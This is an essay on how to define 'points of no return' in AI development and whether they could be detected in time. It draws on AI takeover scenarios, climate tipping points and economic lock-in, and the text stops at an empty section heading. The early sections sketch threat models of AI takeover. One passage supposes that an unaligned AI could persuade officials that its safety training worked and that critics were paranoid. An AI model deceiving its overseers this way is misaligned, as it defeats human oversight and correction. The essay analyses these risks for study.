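# Points of no return in AI development: how to define them and whether they can be detected in time

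## What is a point of no return, and why might it come before the harm?

A point of no return is the last time at which a given actor, with given means, still has a reasonable chance of avoiding a given outcome. Pilots use the phrase for the place on a long flight beyond which the aircraft no longer has the fuel to go back. Climate scientists apply a similar idea to ice sheets that will go on melting, and economists to technologies that have become too costly to replace. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the feared outcome is usually a loss of control or some other lasting catastrophe. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or shut down AI systems. Before the feared outcome occurs, people may lose the chance of correction, which means stopping, reversing or redirecting a course of AI development after finding it harmful.

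Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people should plan around this earlier loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who according to Lawfare now directs the AI Futures Project, had noticed that people planning careers in reducing AI risk thought a plan that takes many years to pay off is a bad one if AI might take over soon. He agreed, but thought they were using the wrong date. "Takeover" suggests AI systems in firm political control, giving orders and monopolising violence, and by then the chance to prevent it may have been gone for years. He argued that the date that matters is when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much.

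A point of no return that comes before a takeover can greatly reduce the time left for useful work. Someone who expects a takeover in twenty years and needs eight years of study seems to have twelve years of useful work ahead. If the point of no return comes in ten years, that person has only two years of useful work.

### A few terms

Kokotajlo's examples need a few terms explained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is a program of that kind. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected units and repeatedly adjust the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights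 and enough hardware can run the model, and some developers put their weights online for anyone to download.

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which includes chips and the software and data centres around them. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most compute-intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a trained model to turn an input into an output, known as inference, also uses chips.

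Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is a tendency to use them in ways that conflict with these. The relevant intentions may be those of a developer, a user or society as a whole, depending on the context.

By December 2026 frontier models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) lists progress on such tasks among the signs that AI development has sped up. Models still struggle with complex real-world work, and Wiblin describes experiments that measure this gap by leaving AI managers to run a real café and shop.

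### Three ways to be too late

In Kokotajlo's first case, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent that nobody knows how to align, and keeps it isolated from the outside world. Rivals will soon build their own version, leaving too little time to find an alignment method or convince them of the danger. They will therefore release an unaligned system, which the first developer could oppose only by releasing another. No harm has occurred yet, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled, even if the actual conquest takes years. This assumes that nobody can stop the rivals, whereas a government able to halt every project at once could still intervene.

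In another case, companies have built many weak, narrow AIs into the economy, each good at one job or a few. Capabilities are improving much faster than alignment methods, and so much money is coming in that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. People could still switch the machines off, but there is no political majority for doing so, and those who want one wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. This looks the most reversible of the three situations, because an accident or a change of government can shift political opinion but cannot supply a missing alignment method.

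In the remaining case, AI is not yet good at much except changing minds, but persuasion tools have already ruined what Kokotajlo calls collective epistemology, a society's shared ability to work out what is true. Every subject has become tribal, and factions with more money and data hold the attention of governments and AI developers, who therefore never take the risks seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI have become worse at seeking the truth. This loss of judgement is hard to detect because people need judgement to notice that theirs has failed. The scenario doesn't require an AI system that is misaligned or has escaped anyone's control.

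These are sketches, and Kokotajlo neither assigns them probabilities nor tries to show that any of them is under way. They establish that the last chance to act can come before the harm, and that this can happen for quite different reasons. They give no evidence about how long the gap would be in practice.

### The time of action

Kokotajlo credits the same idea to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. Ord explained it in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He wanted to focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event itself. He defines an existential catastrophe as happening when humanity loses its potential, even if nobody has died yet.

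Ord estimated a one in six chance that humanity will fail to get through the century with its potential intact. That figure includes futures in which people alive in 2100 are well but warming has gone too far for anyone to prevent a later collapse. A forecaster who counted only deaths within the century would leave those futures out.

Ord's clearest example is an asteroid. The critical date is the last one on which people could have launched a mission to deflect it, or the last on which they could have begun storing enough food to survive the impact. People who miss the launch date may still have time to store food, so the point of no return for being hit can pass before the one for starving. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction, because one that is ten kilometres across has about a thousand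 times the mass of one that is a single kilometre across. With those methods, no launch date would be early enough to deflect an asteroid that large.

Ord also gave a reason for hope that bears on Kokotajlo's political example. He thought the risk this century would be about one in three if people carried on mostly as before, but he halved that estimate because he expected them to react as dangerous technologies matured, partly in response to near misses that nobody could ignore. That hope depends on the near misses happening while a reaction can still help.

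### Three dates

Three dates are easy to confuse: when an outcome becomes unavoidable, when anyone can know that it has, and when people feel the harm. We should learn of a large asteroid's impact before it becomes unavoidable, because astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids near Earth and plotted their courses for the coming century. Comets are harder to detect and come in fast from the outer solar system, so an observer might first see one when it is already too late to launch a mission to deflect it.

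A ship too close to the rocks to turn is a more everyday case. A heavy vessel needs distance to stop or change course, and if its engine fails within that distance, a collision becomes unavoidable while the ship is still undamaged. Something close to this happened to the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship, in Baltimore on 26 March 2024. It first lost power at about 01:25, roughly 0.6 miles from the Francis Scott Key Bridge, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The crew restored power, but it failed again less than a quarter of a mile from the bridge. Fortune (2024) reported that the crew restored it a second time, but too late. One of the pilots ordered a last turn of the rudder, but the main engine was still off and provided no thrust to help the ship steer. At about 01:29 the ship struck a pier and much of the bridge fell.

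Six highway workers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the blackout to one loose wire and concluded in *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) that the ship had lost propulsion so near the bridge that nothing the pilots tried could work. For the people on board, the point of no return came somewhere in those four minutes, quite possibly at the first blackout, when they still had good reason to think they might recover. They learned a little later that they could not, and the harm came after that. gCaptain noted that the ship had also lost power twice the day before, which was a reason to look harder at its electrical system but little indication that a bridge would fall.

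The pilots' mayday call came too late to avoid the collision, but it let police stop traffic to the bridge, which the NTSB found prevented a greater loss of life. No equally quick message reached the road crew. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* also lists, as part of the probable cause, that the bridge lacked protection against ship strikes, which the Maryland Transportation Authority could have added if it had done the risk assessment recommended by a national association of highway officials. The authority had years to prevent the collapse, while the ship's crew had minutes to prevent the collision. A date for a point of no return therefore means little unless it specifies who would act and which outcome they would be trying to avoid.

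In 1980 a 390-foot ship lost propulsion and hit the same bridge, but did only minor damage. The *Dali* was ten times its size. A near miss can warn people, as Ord hoped, but it can also reassure them about a danger that is still growing.

People who learn of the danger while the outcome is still avoidable can prevent it, but those who learn later can only limit the damage. Kokotajlo's examples differ in when people recognise their position. The developers with the boxed system recognise theirs at once but cannot convince anyone else in time. The would-be reformers of a profitable industry understand theirs mainly in hindsight, and a public whose judgement has failed might never find out.

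### Growth as a late signal

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come. Faster growth is an obvious warning sign to look for because it would be a large, public change, and some forecasters have defined the arrival of transformative AI by its effect on growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, proposed calling AI's rise "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

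Faster growth and an AI-induced point of no return would both result from advancing AI capabilities, each after a delay. We should expect them together only if much the same capabilities cause both and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo sees reasons for growth to lag. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories, displacing established firms and making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for most of that, but it might still be worth the price as the hidden strategist of a political faction. An unaligned system might not need to seize power. It could be enough to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably already be saying. AI tools for research might also improve so quickly that dangerous systems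 exist before older inventions have spread through the economy.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. This supports the narrow claim that a decisive shift in power can precede an economic boom, though it is weaker evidence for a point of no return. Kokotajlo thinks one had probably passed by 1700, when non-Westerners could do little to change who would dominate the world, or at least would have found it much harder than in 1000 or 1500. But most of the colonies later became independent, so whether 1700 was past the point of no return depends on whether the outcome in question is conquest or permanent rule.

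Kokotajlo also grants that the arguments are inconclusive and that growth could accelerate before the point of no return. Growth would give some warning if the skills that enrich an economy are the same ones that let an AI system outmanoeuvre its opponents, and if they take effect at a similar pace. In a later review, he still stood by the essay and judged that the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up.

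A point of no return may not fall on a single day. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future could decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. Suppose a government's chance of preventing some outcome starts at 80 per cent and falls by ten points a year. Someone who considers 50 per cent a reasonable chance will place the point of no return at year three, while someone who accepts 20 per cent will place it at year six, even though they agree on the facts.

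Points of no return worsen what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on AI too early may impose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A point of no return would set a deadline for acting, possibly one that nobody can see, yet acting on a false alarm would be no less harmful. So it matters how to define the point precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has passed, and whether anyone could anticipate it in time to act.

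## How does climate science define tipping points and irreversibility?

Climate scientists have spent decades studying changes that people may be unable to undo, and their terms are a good starting point for defining points of no return in AI development. In the glossary of *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". In the same glossary, a change is abrupt if it is much faster than the changes typical of the system's history. A changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would need much longer than that to restore the old one.

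The IPCC's 2021 definition includes the words "often" and "and/or", so a tipping point need not be sudden or permanent. Its 2019 definition was stricter, stating that a tipped system does not return to its initial state even after the pressure on it eases. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, still includes the 2019 wording in its glossary entry *tipping point*. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), written by specialists in the subject, allows for slow and reversible tipping but requires the change to become self-perpetuating. Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which would keep melting without further warming once it was below a critical thickness.

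The IPCC defines irreversibility relative to a timescale. If an ice sheet would take 5,000 years to regrow, its loss is irreversible on the timescales that matter to governments, but not on geological ones. The IPCC also counts only natural recovery, not anything people might do to speed it up. Wang and colleagues, in a 2023 review, asked instead whether a system could return to its earlier state within a century if the opposite pressure acted on it. Their test is closer to what correction means for AI, where nobody expects natural processes to restore the earlier state.

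### Abrupt, irreversible or neither

*Natural system impacts of overshoot pathways* (Hayman, Huntingford and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK government, lists the IPCC's judgements on abruptness and reversibility alongside thresholds from a 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. The thresholds are in degrees of global warming since pre-industrial times, with the range of estimates in brackets.

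| System | Threshold (°C) | Time the change would take (years) | Could it be abrupt? | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 | No | Not for millennia |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 | Yes | Not for decades to millennia |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 | Yes (low confidence) | Not for several decades |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 | Yes (medium confidence) | Yes, over centuries |
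| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 | Yes | Yes, in years to decades |

Greenland's ice could pass a tipping point and then take ten thousand years to disappear, with no abrupt change at any stage. Arctic winter sea ice could collapse within a couple of decades and return almost as quickly if the climate cooled. A change can also be irreversible without involving a tipping point, which is how Wang and colleagues classify the release of frozen methane from the sea floor. The IPCC counts a West Antarctic collapse lasting 2,000 years as abrupt because it compares a change with the system's own past, not with a human lifetime.

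The speed of a development in AI is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone could undo it.

### Three causes of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms of tipping. The most familiar is bifurcation-induced tipping, in which conditions change slowly until the system's present state can no longer exist and the system moves to another.

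In noise-induced tipping, a random shock pushes the system out of one stable state and into another, even if average conditions stay the same. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) gives the abrupt warmings of the last ice age as an example.

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than a system can adjust, even though the same change, spread over a longer time, would have done no lasting damage. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very simple model of the Earth's temperature. The model adjusted when the parameter for the speed of change was 0.16 but tipped when it was 0.18, although the start and end conditions were identical in both runs.

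The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) may collapse if the climate changes too quickly. The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. The flow helps sustain itself because the salt it brings makes the northern water denser. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, and the flow weakens further. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 0.5 parts per million a year, and the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming. When they raised carbon dioxide faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C. They doubt that a single warming threshold for the AMOC is meaningful.

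Faster change isn't always worse. In the simplified ocean model in *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025), pushing the system faster could prevent the Atlantic overturning circulation from collapsing after it briefly crossed the threshold, because the initial loss of salt in the north caused another current to carry more salt there.

### A worked example

A single equation shows how a threshold works:

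dx/dt = x − x³ + λ

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and λ (lambda) is the outside pressure. When λ is 0, x can rest at −1 or at +1. It can also balance at 0, like a ball on a hilltop, but the slightest push sends it toward −1 or +1. Suppose people want to keep the system in the lower state, near −1.

As λ rises, the lower resting state and the hilltop move towards each other, so a smaller sudden shock can push x over the top. When λ is 0, the shock must be 1. At λ = 0.2, the two points are at about −0.88 and −0.21, and a shock of 0.67 is enough. At λ = 0.35, it takes only 0.29. A system can therefore become much easier to tip by accident before the pressure reaches any threshold.

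The threshold can be calculated from the resting points, where dx/dt is zero and so λ = x³ − x. On the lower branch, this expression peaks where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. The threshold is the value of λ there, 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. At that value the lower state meets the hilltop and both vanish, so x climbs towards the upper state, the only one left.

If λ then falls to just under 0.385, the lower state exists again, but a system that has already settled in the upper state stays there. By symmetry, the upper state disappears only when λ falls below −0.385, so λ must fall by twice the distance between zero and the original threshold. This is called hysteresis, which means that conditions have to go back well past the original threshold before the system returns to its original state.

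This equation can show slow drift and shocks, but not rate-induced tipping. If λ rises quickly but stops below 0.385, x lags behind the stable equilibrium, on the safe side, and later settles there.

### After the threshold

The point of no return comes after the system crosses the threshold. Suppose λ jumps to 0.5 and stays there until someone resets it, with x starting at −0.577, where the lower state has just vanished. If x is still below the hilltop for the reset value of λ when the reset happens, it slides back to the lower state, but if it has passed that hilltop, it continues to the upper one.

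The time available, in arbitrary units, is the integral of dx/(x − x³ + 0.5) from the starting point to the hilltop.

| λ reset to | The reset fails once x passes | Time until then | Share of the journey to the upper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.21 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 33% |
| −0.2 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Below −0.385 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

All of these resets take λ well below the threshold, yet they have different deadlines. Someone who can only reduce λ to 0.2 runs out of time first. Someone who can push it below −0.385 never runs out of time, although recovery may be slow and real damage may occur in the meantime. The model has a single threshold, but its point of no return depends on how strong a correction is available. Anyone who gives a date for a point of no return therefore has to specify the means available, as well as the actor and the outcome.

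Each further increase in strength also adds less time. Going from a reset of 0.2 to a reset of 0 adds about half a unit, and another improvement of the same size adds about a third. This happens because x accelerates. It moves six times faster at 0.21 than it did at the start, so most of the available time passes while x appears to change little. Even the latest of these deadlines falls before x is halfway to its new state.

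### How long can an overshoot last?

Climate researchers call a temporary crossing of a threshold an overshoot. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, challenged the common assumption that passing a threshold commits the world to tipping. Their rule is that a system avoids tipping if

χ < 16τ²/tₑ²

where tₑ is the time spent above the threshold and τ is roughly how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. The remaining term, χ (chi), is the size of the overshoot, divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle. An earlier paper, Ritchie's *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017), had derived the underlying relationship.

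An imaginary system might recover in 100 years, have a threshold of 4°C and end up at 1.5°C. If it spends 400 years above the threshold, it can peak up to 2.5°C beyond it without tipping. Doubling that time to 800 years cuts the limit to a quarter, about 0.6°C.

Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on simple models of four climate systems. In the AMOC model, with the threshold set at 4°C, the circulation collapsed when warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C over about 3,500 years. When warming peaked at 6°C and returned over 1,150 years, the circulation weakened sharply but then recovered, because the overshoot, though larger, was shorter.

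Whether the peak or the duration of warming matters more also depends on the system. In one scenario, warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C. The ice cap disappeared, but the Amazon survived because warming never reached the forest's threshold. In another, warming peaked at 5°C and settled within 120 years. The ice cap survived, but the Amazon died back. Slow systems could tolerate centuries above their thresholds, while the Amazon and the Indian monsoon could tolerate only decades or years.

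These models are deliberately simple and use thresholds that the researchers chose, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The rule also assumes that conditions rise and fall symmetrically. According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the permitted peak for short overshoots is substantially smaller than the rule's inverse-square relationship implies. Systems also affect each other. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026), a weakening AMOC can push the Amazon past its own threshold, and whether the forest recovers depends on how strongly they are linked and how long the AMOC stays weak.

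Peter Cox, one of Ritchie's co-authors, concluded in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. In the same article, Lade, another scientist, worried that people would misread Ritchie's paper as permission to wait a century.

### A collapse that arrives centuries late

More detailed simulations of the AMOC also show long delays. In *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025) ran a climate model of medium complexity from 1995 to the year 3000, with ten runs for each of three emissions scenarios. The circulation survived in the low-emissions runs they illustrate and collapsed in every high-emissions run. Under intermediate emissions, carbon dioxide followed the same path in every run, but small differences in starting conditions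 caused the circulation to collapse in some runs and persist in others.

In the model, the circulation could fluctuate for centuries or even millennia before settling into the weak state if carbon dioxide was just above the level at which the present circulation loses its stability. Börner and colleagues therefore prefer the term "tipping window", a range in which nobody can predict what the system will do. They warn against treating the results as projections, since the model is simplified and leaves out other influences such as methane. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found a lag of up to 1,300 years between crossing the tipping point and the collapse.

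A long delay leaves time for correction, but it also makes the need for correction hard to see, because the circulation can look much as it did before. In the intermediate scenario, nobody could have predicted which runs would collapse, even with perfect knowledge of future emissions, so a point of no return for a system like this can only be expressed as a probability.

### Which systems are near their thresholds?

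Timothy Lenton and colleagues conclude in the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, with global warming at about 1.4°C. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) estimate the threshold at 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. They note that warming has passed the central estimate and that in 2024 it exceeded the top of the range. The Guardian reported in *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says* that a bleaching event under way since January 2023 had hit more than 80 per cent of reefs.

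The warming threshold for coral reefs is less certain than the damage to them. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated it in 2022 at 1.5°C, with a range of 1 to 2°C. Warming is close to that central estimate but not past it. A single year above the range is also weaker evidence of crossing the threshold than a sustained average, because the thresholds refer to long-term warming.

The headline of Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) is a stronger claim than Lenton and colleagues make. According to their report, as quoted in the Guardian, reefs could survive at a meaningful scale if warming is reduced as fast as possible to 1.2°C, and eventually to 1°C or less. Reducing overfishing and pollution would also help them survive. If that is right, the reefs have passed a tipping point, but people still have a chance to save some of them by cooling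 the planet, which no government has yet shown it can do.

For other systems, Lenton and colleagues describe a rising risk. They think parts of the polar ice sheets may already have tipped, which would eventually raise sea level by several metres. They warn that widespread Amazon dieback could occur below 2°C of warming. The central estimate from 2022 was 3.5°C, but it left out deforestation, which theirs includes. They also think the AMOC could collapse below 2°C, near the low end of the older range of 1.4 to 8°C. The IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly this century. Some researchers see statistical signs of an earlier collapse, but others dispute them.

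### Is "tipping point" a useful label?

*'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term does more harm than good. The term now covers ice sheet loss, the spread of electric cars and cuts in food waste, which have little in common. Arctic summer sea ice was the first proposed climate tipping point, but it seems to shrink in proportion to warming and seems able to recover.

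Critics also object to the idea that tipping happens at a single point. If a threshold exists, identical conditions should always produce the same result, even if scientists don't know where the threshold is. Some models of the AMOC, including the one Börner and colleagues used, don't behave that way. Even if there is a real threshold, an estimate that ranges from 1.4 to 8°C of warming is of little use for setting a target. Kopp and colleagues report that many participants in the 2017 climate negotiations confused the agreed limits on warming with physical thresholds. People who believe that 1.5°C is a physical threshold may give up once the world passes it, or stop trusting scientists when no catastrophe follows.

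For policy, they suggest asking what people would do differently if they knew a tipping point was close. For most climate examples, the answer is to cut emissions faster, which was already the right thing to do, or to attempt an emergency intervention such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The question is also useful for AI, where even an accurate warning has little value if it would not change anyone's decision.

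Researchers who use the term have defended it, but not in direct reply to Kopp and colleagues. Manjana Milkoreit, an editor of the Global Tipping Points report, told the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) that tipping points pose "distinct governance challenges" and require new or reformed institutions. Lenton and colleagues argue that anyone who waits for certainty that a system has tipped will act too late. They also agree with their critics that every fraction of a degree of warming matters.

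Evidence on how the public reacts to talk of tipping points is limited. Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment that gave some people information about gradual climate change and others about tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought the problem was. This result counts against both the hope that talk of tipping points spurs people to act and the fear that it makes them despair.

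Critics have a good physical case against precise thresholds, but a weaker one against the concept of a tipping point. Describing every risk as growing a little with each fraction of a degree would leave out hysteresis, which can make a correction that would be sufficient this year useless later.

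## How does economics define lock-in, and when can it be undone?

Economists call a similar difficulty in markets lock-in. A state is locked in when it persists because leaving it costs more the longer it lasts, or because those who hold power can prevent change. Economists' standard cases involve rising costs, while AI safety researchers worry more about people or machines with enough power to lock in their values or a political order.

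Lock-in grows out of path dependence. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter because its typebars tended to jam. Remington took over production in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, some with the most common letters in the middle row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

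David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine, and a machine was worth more to an employer if many typists could use it (David calls this technical interrelatedness). Each new QWERTY typist gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each purchase gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY, so the system became cheaper to use as it grew. Typists could not easily unlearn QWERTY, but manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

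### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer, modeled this kind of story mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He wrote a first version in 1983 at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, which says the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get published.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and can't delay or change their choice. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable with every person who adopts it.

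The economist Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, and each group values its favourite by 2 more than the alternative. Someone who prefers B will therefore choose A if

0.1 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > 2

which means once A leads by more than 20. Until one side has such a lead, all the newcomers follow their own taste, and the lead wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Once A is 21 ahead, both groups choose A, and its lead grows with every arrival.

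*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the "gambler's ruin" problem from probability theory. With these numbers, one technology captures the market after an average of 441 adopters. If A is ahead by ten, it has a 74 per cent chance of winning. Even someone who knows everybody's tastes can't predict at the start which technology will win, much as nobody could predict which of the ocean simulations with identical emissions would end in collapse.

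After the market has locked in to A, a government can still pay people to choose B. When A leads by 50, its popularity is worth 5 to the next adopter. Someone who prefers B would need a subsidy of 3 to choose it, and someone who prefers A would need 7. Paying only those who prefer B would, on average, stop the lead from growing but not reduce it. To eliminate the lead, the government would have to pay every new adopter to choose B. The totals below are averages and assume that the government pays each person the minimum needed.

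| A's lead | Subsidy for the next adopter who prefers B | Total cost of bringing B level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 56 |
| 50 | 3 | 137 |
| 100 | 8 | 515 |

In this model, lock-in means that exit becomes increasingly expensive but never impossible. A government with 100 to spend can bring B level if B trails by no more than 42, and one with 500 can do so if B trails by no more than 98. Those gaps are the two governments' points of no return, and both come well after the market has locked in.

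Arthur argued in an earlier paper (Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*) that a small subsidy won't revive a technology that has fallen behind, and a large one may drive out the leader instead. A government with a clear favourite does best to support it from the start. But the government may not know enough to have a favourite, and Arthur conceded that exploring many unknown technologies is expensive too.

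The result depends on strong assumptions. Adopters cannot wait, they do not consider what later adopters will do, and nobody owns either technology. If the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

In the model with two groups, neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints some people without being an error. Lock-in is an error in another of Arthur's examples, where everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen B instead.

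Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, asked what the people in this example are supposed to know. If they can see how the values will develop, they have reason to expect one another to choose B. An owner of B could also sell it at a loss to the first few customers and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that they thought economists were running together:

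- First-degree path dependence is harmless. An early choice has lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better.
- Second-degree path dependence is regrettable only in hindsight. Another path would have been better, but nobody could have known that when it mattered.
- Third-degree path dependence is avoidable. People knew, or could have known, of a better path that they had a feasible way to take, and they did not take it. The term also covers a bad situation that people could profitably leave today but don't.

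They think the first two are common but doubt that markets produce much of the third, because people who stand to gain from a better path will pay to bring it about. Their test case is video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in 1977. Customers preferred VHS, whose tapes could record for longer, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one despite Betamax's early lead.

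Puffert replies that the cases which interest economists usually involve poor foresight, so a test for avoidable errors alone misses most of them. He points out that lock-in determines who wins and loses, even when the overall result is efficient. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, insisted that path dependence does not imply inefficiency.

Their classification also counts a better arrangement as feasible only if it is still better after subtracting every cost of getting there, including the cost of persuading and coordinating people. This is a sensible test for a policy, but a population can rightly conclude every year that leaving would cost too much and still be much worse off than if it had never adopted its current arrangement.

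### The argument over QWERTY

David claimed that the market standardised on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. His evidence included a wartime US Navy experiment with August Dvorak's rival layout, patented in the 1930s, in which retraining typists recovered its cost within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes how they eventually found a copy of the Navy study with an organisation that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak increased their speed by 75 per cent, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy had measured the two groups differently, in a way that understated the QWERTY group's gains, and according to a later investigator, Dvorak himself ran the experiment. In a more careful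 government study in 1956, ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

Puffert notes that other studies put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. If it is 5 per cent and switching takes 100 hours of practice, a typist would need about 2,100 hours of typing, or roughly a year full-time, to recover the time. Switching might be worthwhile for a twenty-year-old who types all day, but it wouldn't be for most people, and the gain is too small to make QWERTY a serious mistake.

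David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected that the critics' argument is circular. They infer that QWERTY must be good enough because firms would otherwise have replaced it, but this assumes that markets correct their errors, which is the point in dispute. He also asked why those who doubt the market should carry the whole burden of proof. He has a point about the logic, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the Navy study. Puffert adds that the critics never showed that makers of other keyboards trained typists in the years when QWERTY won, so David's account of how it won could be right even if QWERTY was a good keyboard.

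*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), the newest research, argues that Sholes placed letters on neighbouring typebars only if they rarely occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words long, Galbraith and Kay count 146 cases where two neighbouring typebars would have had to strike in succession with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. On Sholes's typewriter, QWERTY was close to the best available design and hardly an accident. The reason for the layout weakened as typewriters changed and disappeared with computers. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY survived because no rival is much better. Arthur had expected most real cases of lock-in to begin this way, with people adopting something for good reasons and then finding it hard to leave when conditions change.

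*Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested whether people would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did. This counts against the idea that markets often get stuck, although a few people in a laboratory can coordinate much more easily than millions of typists and employers. Keyboards are therefore weak evidence for costly lock-in, but they are also a low-stakes example, and the critics' case is strongest where someone can own the better alternative and charge for it.

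### What a warning in time would change

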